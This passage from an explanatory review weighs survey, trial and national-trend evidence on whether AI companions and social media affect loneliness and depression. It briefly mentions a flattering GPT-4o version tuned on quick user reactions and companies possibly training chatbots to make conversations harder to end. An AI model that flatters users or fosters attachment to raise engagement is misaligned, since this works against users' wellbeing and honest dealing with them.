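*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in the Chinese city of Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than others, and that the difference was larger among those with fewer human connections. Companion users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. This was a one-time survey of a non-random sample, so it cannot show that the AI reduced loneliness. Still, a forecaster who applies the Character.AI results to a 75-year-old widow could easily be wrong.

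### Confiding in a chatbot

People often cite two other studies when arguing about whether companions harm their users, though neither surveyed the same people repeatedly. The first, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, is an earlier paper by much of the same Character.AI team. The researchers surveyed 1,131 users once, and about 240 of them donated their chats. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but slightly over half described the chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

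Users who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships. It was wider among users who were more willing to share personal matters, whereas in human friendships, confiding usually goes with feeling better. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory at Stanford ran the study, said that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

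A one-time survey can't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy. In the donated chats, the most personal conversations were mostly about emotional distress, and some were about suicidal thoughts. People in that state have more to confide, so confiding may be a sign of their unhappiness rather than its cause. Confiding made no significant difference to the gap when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated main reason for using them.

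The second study, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tracked people's Reddit posts before and after they took up companion chatbots, and compared the changes with those among similar users who had not. It used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the companion users. If lonely language rose by three points among companion users and by one point among the others, the estimated effect would be two points. Companion users came to write more about emotions, grief and other people, but also more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Interviews with 15 users also showed both comfort and over-reliance.

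The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is doubtful for people who start using a companion because something bad has just happened, such as a bereavement. People who join a forum for companion users may also write about loneliness more because they now have somewhere to do so, even if they don't feel lonelier. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context and that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

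### How analysts' choices change the answer

The two Character.AI papers differ on one point, the link between intensive use and well-being. In the first, people who used the chatbots more intensively had higher well-being than others with the same main purpose for using them (β = 0.27). In the second, more intensive use was associated with lower well-being among people whose well-being had been equal a year earlier. Many happy, heavy users had also dropped out of the second paper's sample. Both analyses are defensible, and a news story could report either result.

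In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski showed how much an analyst's choices can change a result. They used three large surveys of American and British teenagers, with 355,358 participants in total. Surveys like these contain many questions about mood and several about technology, and an analyst has to decide which to combine and which background factors, such as family income, to adjust for. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of analyses with different combinations of these choices and lined up the results from most negative to most positive, in what researchers call a *specification curve*.

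Some combinations made technology look harmful and others made it look harmless or beneficial, but the typical result was slightly negative. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in teenagers' well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Orben and Przybylski also applied the same procedure to ordinary habits. Eating potatoes regularly had almost as negative an association with well-being as using technology, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

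Researchers analyzing the Character.AI data have a similar range of choices. The six well-being questions can make 63 different scores, since a score can use any one or more of them. There are three measures of chatbot use, and four background factors that can be included or left out in 16 ways. That gives 63 × 3 × 16 = 3,024 possible analyses, not counting the choice of how to treat the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues counted these people as having zero use and got consistent results when they left them out, which is a useful check on one of the many choices.

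Later in 2019, Orben and Przybylski, with Tobias Dienlin, applied the method from their first paper to yearly surveys of more than 12,000 British adolescents. They found small links running both ways between social media use and life satisfaction, and the links varied with how they analyzed the data. In *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health, Especially Among Girls*, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data from the first paper. They objected that the earlier analysis had combined social media with television, and boys with girls, and they disputed some of its adjustments. If social media damages a girl's relationship with her parents, for example, adjusting for that relationship hides part of the harm. With their own analysis choices, they found links of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for girls.

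A specification curve shows how some analytic choices affect the results, but it still depends on which choices the analyst includes. But the dispute has become more specific, and so has later research. In *Windows of Developmental Sensitivity to Social Media*, Orben and colleagues (2022) found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly at around ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Forecasts about AI companions could also be specific about age, but Zhang and colleagues surveyed only adults.

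### Whether to expect another reversal

The HomeNet reversal is a single case, so we can't use it to estimate how often such reversals happen. Its likely causes are a better guide to predicting the effects of AI companions, and some differences between the two studies are relevant to those causes.

| | HomeNet, first report | Character.AI study |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 169 | 439 |
| Experience at the start | New to the internet at home | Half had used Character.AI for over a year |
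| Use | Recorded by software | Reported by users |
| Contact with other people | Surveyed before and after | Surveyed only at the end |

The most convincing explanation for why the 1998 result later reversed is that friends and relatives came online. This does not apply to companions, because a chatbot does not get better at keeping people in touch with their relatives when those relatives start using one too. Inexperience is also unlikely to explain the new result, since half the Character.AI users already had more than a year's experience. In the August 2026 study, how long people had used the platform made no difference to their well-being.

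Product changes could again alter the effects on users, but nobody can say whether for better or worse. Companies might train chatbots to encourage users to call a friend, or to make it harder for users to end a conversation. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal changes and could not tell whether any had affected their participants.

A better reason to expect the result to change is that it is small and fragile. The sample is larger than HomeNet's, but the measure of human contact is weaker. The next estimate of the average effect could easily be zero. A clear average benefit, like the one among computer buyers in 1998–99, seems less likely unless what companions do for people's existing relationships changes in a similar way. The next comparable survey of adults who already use companions will probably find a coefficient between −0.1 and 0.1.

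These surveys predict behaviour better than harm, and they show that heavy users tend to stay heavy users. In the Character.AI study, each standard deviation increase in intensity of use nearly doubled the odds of still using chatbots a year later, and intensive users came to rely on them more for companionship, whatever their original purpose. A company or regulator could use this to predict who will be a committed user next year. The surveys are much less informative about rare severe harm. If it affected one user in 1,000, a sample of 439 would most likely include nobody affected.

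A third survey of the same people would help most if it repeated the questions about time spent with others in person. Researchers could then see whether heavier chatbot use comes before or after a loss of human contact.

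## Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so lonely people cannot sort themselves into the group that uses a technology, as they can in a survey. Most experiments on social media have paid users to leave a platform for a few weeks. Researchers who study AI companions usually ask people to talk to a chatbot every day instead.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

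Shortly before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 1,700 people who wanted $102 or less entered the trial, and the researchers paid roughly a third of them, chosen at random, to deactivate. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that those who deactivated gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Their well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group's.

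Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and a larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that produced the feed experiments. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The treatment groups stayed away for six weeks, and the control groups for only the first of those weeks. Leaving Facebook improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.04 SD. In an exploratory analysis, the Facebook benefit came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women under 25.

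Both trials took place during heated election campaigns, when leaving social media may have been more of a relief than usual. However, the 2020 control groups also left for a week, and if some of the benefit lasted, the comparison understates the effect. I would not expect either problem to turn 0.06 into 0.3.

Studies without a control group find much larger effects. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025), 373 Americans aged 18 to 24 could choose to give up social media for a week, and 295 did. Their anxiety fell by 0.44 SD and their depression by 0.37 SD, while their loneliness did not change significantly. They had chosen a break that they presumably expected to help. Some of them would have felt better a week later anyway, since people often join such studies when they are feeling bad. A forecaster who relied on this result would expect about seven times the benefit that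 the randomised Facebook trial found.

### The dispute over "small"

Two reviews published in 2025 pooled trials of this kind and reached different conclusions. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues included trials in which people either cut down or quit, and found a small average gain in well-being of about 0.17 standard deviations. Lemahieu and colleagues included only trials of complete abstinence, and across ten trials with 4,674 participants they found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction.

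The reviews' results differ less than their conclusions do, because a result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a gain of 0.1 SD. The effects in the two biggest trials were 0.04 to 0.09 SD, smaller than Burnell and colleagues' average. Big trials often show smaller effects than the average when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, but these two also differed from the smaller trials in other ways, such as the age of their participants.

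In a 2026 review, Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch argue against calling the effects "small". They say that averaging over everyone hides greater harm to girls, and the Instagram result for young women is consistent with this. They also argue that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so the trials miss any harm that works through the group.

A small average effect can mean many extra cases of depression, which supports their argument. Suppose 10% of teenagers would score above the threshold for depression without social media. If social media raised everyone's score by 0.17 SD, 13.3% would be above it, an increase of a third. If it raised scores by 0.06 SD, the figure would be 11.1%. The number of extra cases therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right, and most of the people in the trials were adults.

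### Why quitting is a poor test of joining

The critics' forecast was about teenagers who joined social media along with nearly everyone they knew and used it for years. The trials measure what happens when one established user leaves for a few weeks. Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that small effects in such trials are therefore little evidence against the forecast.

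Felton, a researcher at Baylor University, uses two imaginary teenagers to show why joining and quitting social media may have different effects. Alice has used social media heavily for two years and constantly compares herself with others. Three weeks without it may not break that habit. Bill has never used social media, and three weeks of heavy use might be enough to give him the same habit. Joining could then do more harm than quitting undoes. Similarly, in the experiment on X, switching on the ranked feed changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back.

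The benefit of quitting could grow or shrink over time. Three years away might help Alice much more than three weeks, or the pleasure of quitting might wear off.

Felton spends most of the paper on scale. Take a teenager's depression score in three situations: nobody quits, she alone quits, or everybody quits. In symbols, these are Y(0,0), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1), where the first number shows whether she quits and the second whether everyone else does. Averaged over the whole population, the two effects are:

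- local effect = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
- global effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

Subtracting the local effect from the global one leaves Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), the effect of other people's quitting on someone who has already quit. Suppose Y(0,0) is 20, Y(1,0) is 19 and Y(1,1) is 15, with lower scores being better. A trial that pays one teenager to quit would find an improvement of one point, but if everyone quit, scores would improve by five.

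Felton describes several ways other people's social media use could still affect Alice after she quits. Her friends may show her posts on their phones, and if social media has made them anxious, their mood may affect hers. If they arrange everything online, she may miss out on seeing them. News outlets may print more bad news because it spreads well on social media, and she will read it in those outlets. Felton adds that institutions can also adapt in helpful ways, for example when public pressure makes companies remove harmful posts, so the global effect need not be worse than the local one.

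Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured something close to this gap in experiments with American college students, using real payments. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 and $10 respectively to have everyone leave, including themselves. After counting the harm to people who don't use the platforms, the researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. The experiments measured the money students would accept or pay, not their mental health, but they show that local and global effects can have opposite signs.

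As Felton's paper acknowledges, its argument defends the forecast against one objection but provides no evidence that the global effect is large. Anyone could use the argument to explain away every disappointing trial, making the forecast impossible to score, if it didn't also imply a testable prediction. If scale matters, trials that treat whole groups should find bigger effects per person than trials that treat individuals. Felton cites one recent trial of this type, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, which offers "suggestive evidence" of larger effects. Only about a third of the other people in each group complied with the request to deactivate, so the trial was a weak test of what happens when everyone leaves.

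The local effect is still more useful to a parent deciding about one child, but governments need the global effect. In a review commissioned by DSIT, the British government's technology department, 14 academics make the same distinction between effects on individuals and effects on populations.

### The Bradford trial and the British pilots

A trial in Bradford, in the north of England, will restrict social media use for whole school year groups. Amy Orben, whose survey analyses found small links between technology and well-being, leads it with Dan Lewer of Born in Bradford, a long-running health study. About 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from ten schools will take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. An app will limit half the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9pm to 7am. The app covers TikTok,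 Snapchat, Instagram and YouTube, among others, but not WhatsApp, which many families rely on.

The registry entry, *The IRL Trial* (2026), gives a target of 4,500 pupils in 30 to 36 year groups. The restrictions last six weeks, and the main outcome is anxiety. Enrolment was due to start in September 2026 and can continue until the end of March 2027. The team hopes to finish its analysis by mid-summer 2027. Orben says she knows of no earlier high-quality study that removed or greatly reduced social media use among healthy under-18s.

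The design deals with part of the scale problem, since most of a pupil's classmates will be under the same limit. But every school will have at least one unrestricted year group, so some friends and siblings will not be limited. The design also does not test the effects of joining, and six weeks is still short.

The trial could also miss a small effect. In a simple trial with two equal groups and N participants, the smallest effect with an 80% chance of being detected is about 5.6 divided by the square root of N, in SDs. With 4,500 pupils, that is 0.08 SD. But pupils in the same year group resemble one another. If 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups of about 136 pupils, the 4,500 pupils provide only about as much information as 1,200 independent ones, and the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.16 SD. Adjusting for each pupil's anxiety at the start would reduce this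 somewhat. A result of "no significant effect" in 2027 would therefore not rule out an effect of the size that Allcott's teams found in adults, but it would be evidence against the claim that the effect on a whole peer group is several times larger.

The British government has also paid for pilots, which the research company Savanta describes in *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026). In May 2026, teenagers aged 13 to 17 spent a month under one of three rules: 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or no social media apps at all. A fourth group changed nothing. Savanta interviewed 309 young people and their parents before the month began, and participants again afterwards.

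Families with the curfew reported the most consistent improvements in sleep and were the most willing to continue. Removing the apps helped teenagers concentrate but cut them off most from their friends. Families broke the 15-minute rule most often. Many teenagers were irritable at first and calmer after the first week, so a one-week trial may mostly measure the initial difficulty.

The pilots cannot show what caused any of this, because preference influenced who went into which group and some families switched to another group's rules. Savanta also warns that participants gave up social media while their classmates kept it, which probably made them feel more excluded than a rule for everybody would. The pilots are most useful for designing a trial, because they show which limits families will keep to and that some teenagers move to a laptop or an old phone.

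### Relief after one conversation with a companion

The most favourable evidence for companions comes from short experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and three colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. An earlier version of the paper reports that in the last experiment, which had about 700 participants, people who talked to a companion then scored 25.6 on loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who did not, a difference of 0.40 SD.

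This is a large effect by the standards of the Facebook trials. The researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation, so an earlier question could not have revealed the study's purpose. But they measured how people felt moments after a chat, and their loneliness may return by the next morning. De Freitas and his colleagues also followed people for a week of daily use. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) writes that the benefit returned each day but did not build up, and he calls the relief "acute rather than durable".

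### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks, according to the University of British Columbia's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot did no better than the journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

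The chatbot's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. Li's explanation, according to UBC, is that students could support a human partner in return. Students did reply in kind more often to people than to the bot, which fits this explanation, but the trial did not vary how much support they gave. De Freitas points out that the paired students had briefly met face to face first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A new friend at university can also introduce you to other people, which a chatbot can't. With roughly 100 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, so the chatbot might have been somewhat better or worse than the journal.

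The same limitation applies to the best-known trial of a commercial companion, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). It randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A single comparison of two groups this size would also miss most effects below about 0.4 SD. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, but the measure did not distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, and the trial did not randomise how humanlike people found Replika.

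A larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, for nine combinations in all. According to the abstract on the MIT Media Lab's page, these conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. According to the preprint's abstract, however, personal topics slightly increased loneliness. Because only one of the abstracts includes this effect, it is probably small or sensitive to the analysis.

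People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four outcomes. Headlines picked up this result, but the trial did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so this part of it is no better than a survey at showing cause. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) quotes Cathy Fang, the lead author, asking whether the heavy use or the worse outcomes came first. Fang would also have liked a comparison group without AI. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

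### Friendlier chatbots and the difference between liking and wanting

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and varied how much of it they added while the model wrote replies. A setting of −1 gave a cold, formal chatbot, 0 left the model unchanged, and +1 gave a very warm one that joked and talked about its feelings. By their estimate, the typical model released in 2025 would be at about 0.28 on this scale.

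The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

The warmer chatbots were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but their lead had shrunk to four points by the twentieth conversation. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, particularly by the warmer chatbots. Yet they became sadder when conversations ended, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. People were therefore enjoying the conversations less but becoming more attached. Moderately warm chatbots produced the most enjoyment and attachment, so a company seeking the most attachment would not need to build an extremely warm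 one.

Four weeks of daily conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. With this many participants, the study would probably have detected a benefit of 0.1 SD, so its result is more informative than the null results from studies of a few hundred people.

Some results favour companions. De Freitas describes a six-week trial he co-authored, in which a wellness-oriented companion reduced students' loneliness compared with no programme. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another study in which people who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. The Replika users followed a plan that included regular psychological assessments, so the benefit may have come from the plan as much as from the chatbot. A product built and used as part of a well-being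 programme may work differently from one that people start using on their own.

### The French trial of 2026

The largest trial so far points towards harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of a French sample to talk to AI about personal matters every day for four weeks, using any tool they liked. The others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample as 12,365 people. The group that talked to AI rated the conversations as pleasant, but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time in person with friends and family.

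Fréget and colleagues registered their plan in January 2026, before the trial began. The plan allowed for opposing effects. Talking to AI might encourage people to dwell on their concerns or help them work through them, and it might support their relationships or take time from them. Because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and committed to neither prediction, they had less room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

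In the plan, the researchers also calculated that with 8,000 people finishing, the trial could detect an effect as small as 0.06 SD. A clear result therefore does not imply a big effect on anyone.

A more serious problem is that the trial cannot show whether the harm came from the chatbot or from daily talk about personal matters, because the control group did nothing special. The chatbot group was told to talk about experiences, feelings, goals or concerns every day, and people who dwell on their problems daily may feel worse whether they use a chatbot or a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, personal topics slightly increased loneliness, which fits this explanation.

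Participants were also following instructions, whereas most companion users choose to talk to a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people found emotional support from an AI better only if they had chosen it, though talking to one changed whom they preferred to talk to later even if they had not. The French result may therefore overstate the harm to people who seek out companions. It is better evidence about what happens when a company or health service encourages everybody to confide in a chatbot.

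### How well people predicted their own reactions

In De Freitas's experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people underestimated how much a companion would relieve their loneliness. These experiments are the clearest case in which researchers could compare people's predictions with what happened to them.

Over longer periods, the mistake seems to go the other way. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users' ratings after the first conversation poorly predicted how engaging they would find a warm chatbot a month later. This matters to companies that train or select models on quick reactions, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. People seem to have misjudged Facebook too. In the 2018 trial, participants who had spent four weeks off Facebook wanted less money to go without it for a further period than participants who had kept using it.

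Researchers did not always do better. Li told UBC that the team had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student. Guingrich and Graziano correctly predicted that Replika would not be more habit-forming than word games. According to De Freitas, the word games were more habit-forming a month after the trial.

### Felton's three differences applied to companions

The companion trials come closer to the forecasts than the social media trials do, but only on one of Felton's three points.

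| | What people do | For how long | Who else does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of leaving social media | Quit after years of use | Mostly one to three weeks, six in the largest | Almost nobody they know |
| Bradford trial | Cut down to an hour a day | Six weeks | Their school year group |
| Companion trials | Start or increase use | One conversation to six weeks | Almost nobody they know |
| Forecasts about either technology | Start | Years | Much of the population |

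Even the first column needs a qualification. In De Freitas's last experiment, 54% of participants had already used a companion app, and a third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. For these people, the trials measured the effect of using AI more. Separate results for the other two-thirds in Kirk's trial would better test the effect of starting.

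The biggest limitation of these experiments is their short duration. In the HomeNet project, the link between internet use and loneliness lasted more than a year before it faded, so a month-long trial would have missed the reversal. Attachment to a chatbot might also take longer than four weeks to affect people's friendships, or the novelty might wear off and people might stop using it.

Scale probably matters less for companions than for social media, but some of Felton's routes could still apply. Companions could affect non-users either because their friends turn to a chatbot or because institutions change. For example, if care homes that buy companions cut visiting hours, residents who refuse the companion would lose visiting time too.

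A trial could test this by offering companions to everyone in some care homes and to nobody in others, then surveying all the residents, including those who never used them. Felton suggests that researchers could use trials of whole groups to study widespread access to generative AI. To study duration, the French economists could survey the 12,365 participants they have already recruited again in 2027, asking who still talks to a chatbot and how many dinners they ate alone in the past week.

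## National trends, rollouts and bans

The best-known forecast about social media concerned a whole generation, which is too many people to assign to groups in an experiment. National surveys can follow a generation. Some events, called *natural experiments*, also come close to a generation-wide experiment because they change who can use a product for reasons unrelated to how users feel. Facebook's spread from college to college was a natural experiment, and Australia's age limit for social media and the sudden withdrawal of some AI companions may be others.

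### The case against the smartphone

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, made the forecast famous in 2017 with an article in *The Atlantic*, "Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?" She described young people as "on the brink of the worst mental-health crisis in decades" and blamed much of this on their phones. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argued that a "phone-based childhood" had replaced a "play-based" one in the early 2010s. Twenge (2023), in *Here are 13 Other Explanations For The Adolescent Mental Health Crisis*, gives the most systematic version of the argument, which has five premises:

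1. Teenage depression really did rise.
2. It rose suddenly in the early 2010s, just as teenagers got smartphones.
3. It rose in many rich countries at about the same time.
4. Teenagers who use social media heavily are more depressed, and social media could plausibly be the cause because it cuts into sleep and time with friends.
5. No rival explanation fits the timing and the countries.

Few critics now dispute that depression rose. Twenge relies mainly on surveys that ask a cross-section of teenagers about symptoms, so the results can't be inflated by doctors diagnosing depression more readily. She adds that emergency admissions for self-harm nearly doubled among American girls aged 15 to 19 and quadrupled among those aged 10 to 14. But the economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie traced much of the rise in suicide-related visits in New Jersey's hospital records to changes in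 screening and record-keeping. Suicides also rose, which a change in hospital coding can't explain.

Twenge shows that depression rose alongside smartphone ownership between 2012 and 2019, while unemployment fell. This is good evidence against blaming the economy in those years, but it is less convincing against an earlier economic cause. In a 2024 review of *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*, Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, pointed to the hardship that families suffered after the 2008 financial crisis, which could affect children years later. The American suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 also began rising after 2007, when hardly any of them had a smartphone.

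Haidt stresses the international evidence most. In his preface to Twenge's article, he asks how American school shootings or opioids could have sent girls "from Iceland to New Zealand" to psychiatric wards. This is a strong objection to purely American explanations, but the pattern across countries is less consistent than his question implies. Brown (2025), in an opinion piece titled *Young People's Mental Health Is Improving. Tech Alarmists Take Note*, points out that teenage suicide rose in some countries but stayed flat or fell in others that had adopted the same technology. Odgers cited an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of Facebook and well-being. In response, Haidt's newsletter ran an article questioning the Gallup World Poll, a survey that such analyses rely on.

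Odgers mainly objected to the fourth premise. She wrote that studies following young people over time suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Other critics called the link too weak to matter. The correlation between social media use and depression among girls is about 0.20, so use accounts for only 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences in depression between them. Twenge replies that this is the wrong measure. In the same data, girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were three times as likely to be depressed as those who spent none.

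A hypothetical example shows how both positions can be partly right. Suppose 10% of light users and 30% of heavy users are depressed. If the share of heavy users grows from 10% to 40% and social media causes the whole gap, the overall rate of depression rises from 12% to 18%, a large increase for a link described as weak. If half of the gap exists because depressed girls use social media more, the rate rises only to 15%. The example leaves out Twenge's argument that social media also harms girls who avoid it, because their friends no longer meet up.

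Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University in Florida, pooled 27 social media experiments in 2024 and found a statistically insignificant average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. A three-part reply listed in After Babel's *Responses to Skeptics* argues that trials lasting several weeks do show benefits and that Ferguson's null result depends on errors. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Allcott and colleagues also found an effect of 0.09 when people left Facebook in 2018. Ferguson, who spent years disputing the claim that violent video games make people violent, sees the concern about social media as another moral panic. He compares it to earlier alarms over new media, most of which look exaggerated now.

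The argument by elimination is the weakest of the five. Twenge rejects each rival explanation because it cannot account for the rise alone, but she makes an exception for the decline in children's independence, which she writes doesn't work well alone but does when combined with smartphones. By the same reasoning, critics could combine other explanations, such as a recession's after-effects, better screening and growing pressure at school. Twenge's own research found that teenagers, mostly European, reported more school pressure over the same years, though internet use matched the rise in anxiety more closely.

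Zach Rausch, Haidt's chief researcher, has been more cautious than the book's title. He told Fortune that they might be "somewhat wrong about just how much it can explain", but insisted that the effect was substantial.

### The forecast meets the years after 2021

Twenge's 2017 warning held up at first. Haidt recalls, in his introduction to Twenge's *Academic Pressure Cannot Explain the Mental Illness Epidemic*, that other psychologists accused her of fomenting a panic over two or three years of data. Depression then kept rising for four more years, so anyone who had dismissed the increase as a blip was wrong.

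The most widely used figures come from a yearly survey by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US federal agency. The survey counts a teenager as having had a *major depressive episode* if, for at least two weeks, they had low mood or lost interest in daily activities on most days, along with problems such as poor sleep or concentration (SAMHSA, *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year*, 2025). The table's 2021 and 2024 figures come from AONL, an American association of nursing leaders, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, and its 2025 figures come from SAMHSA (2026).

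| Americans aged 12–17, past year | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive episode | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 12.9% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Suicide attempt | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Depression among the teenagers surveyed fell by more than a quarter in four years. Most of the fall came before 2025. The latest change, 0.3 points, is too small to distinguish from chance in a survey of about 14,000, and the small rise in suicidal thoughts and attempts could also be chance. But *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*, from The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, reports that emergency departments also saw more suspected suicide attempts by teenagers in 2025 than in 2024.

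The share of teenagers using the main social media platforms daily changed little while depression fell. In Pew Research Center's 2022 survey, 77% of teenagers used YouTube daily, 58% TikTok, 51% Snapchat and 50% Instagram. According to Brown, the 2025 figures were 76% for YouTube, 61% for TikTok, 46% for Snapchat and 55% for Instagram. Teenagers therefore did not leave these platforms in large numbers, but the figures count only daily users and would not show a drop from five hours a day to three.

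The pandemic is the explanation for the recent decline that best fits the theory. Lockdowns isolated teenagers and kept them on screens, so depression rose above its earlier trend in 2021 and has since come back down. Twenge has always treated the pandemic as adding to an older problem. The 2025 rate is close to the 15.7% of 2019, which was almost double the 8.2% of 2011, so the decline doesn't refute the alarm she raised in 2017.

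Between 2011 and 2019 the rate rose by nearly one point a year. If phones were driving that rise and the pandemic merely interrupted it, the rate would have reached about 21% by 2025, six points above the actual figure. Haidt wrote in early 2023, in *The new CDC report shows that Covid added little*, that the pandemic had barely changed the trend. If so, the end of the pandemic cannot explain a fall of nearly six points.

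These comparisons have limitations. SAMHSA began interviewing people online as well as in person during the pandemic, and its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* supports comparisons only back to 2021, using adjusted figures for that year. In 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the entire team of scientists running the survey, according to OPB's *Teen suicide is on the decline, new federal data shows* (2025). But the Healthy Minds Study, a separate survey of American college students, also shows an improvement. The share who had thought about suicide in the past year fell from 15% in 2022 to 11% in 2025, below the 14% of 2019, Brown reports.

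Nobody attached a date or probability to the claim that depression would stay high while phone use did, so strictly it cannot be scored. If we read it as a forecast that depression would keep rising, it was right until 2021 and has been wrong about the direction since. The theory's supporters still defend it. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026, Twenge again said that the surge in mental health problems lined up "perfectly" with the spread of smartphones and social media, using a chart that ends in 2019.

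One of Haidt's predictions can almost be tested. He wrote that adolescents' mental health would improve substantially within two years in a community where most parents and schools adopted his four reforms: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more independent play. Such a community is hard to find, since most children still get a phone before 14.

The same fall in depression shows why a national trend is weak evidence of cause. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by 2025, 28% of American teenagers used chatbots daily. Teenage depression fell throughout that period. A promoter of AI companions could plot both trends on one chart and claim that chatbots had cut teenage depression by a quarter. The timing fits, and the mechanism is plausible, since a teenager can talk to a chatbot at 2am. Few people who accept the chart about smartphones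 would accept this one, and they would be right to ask for better evidence.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

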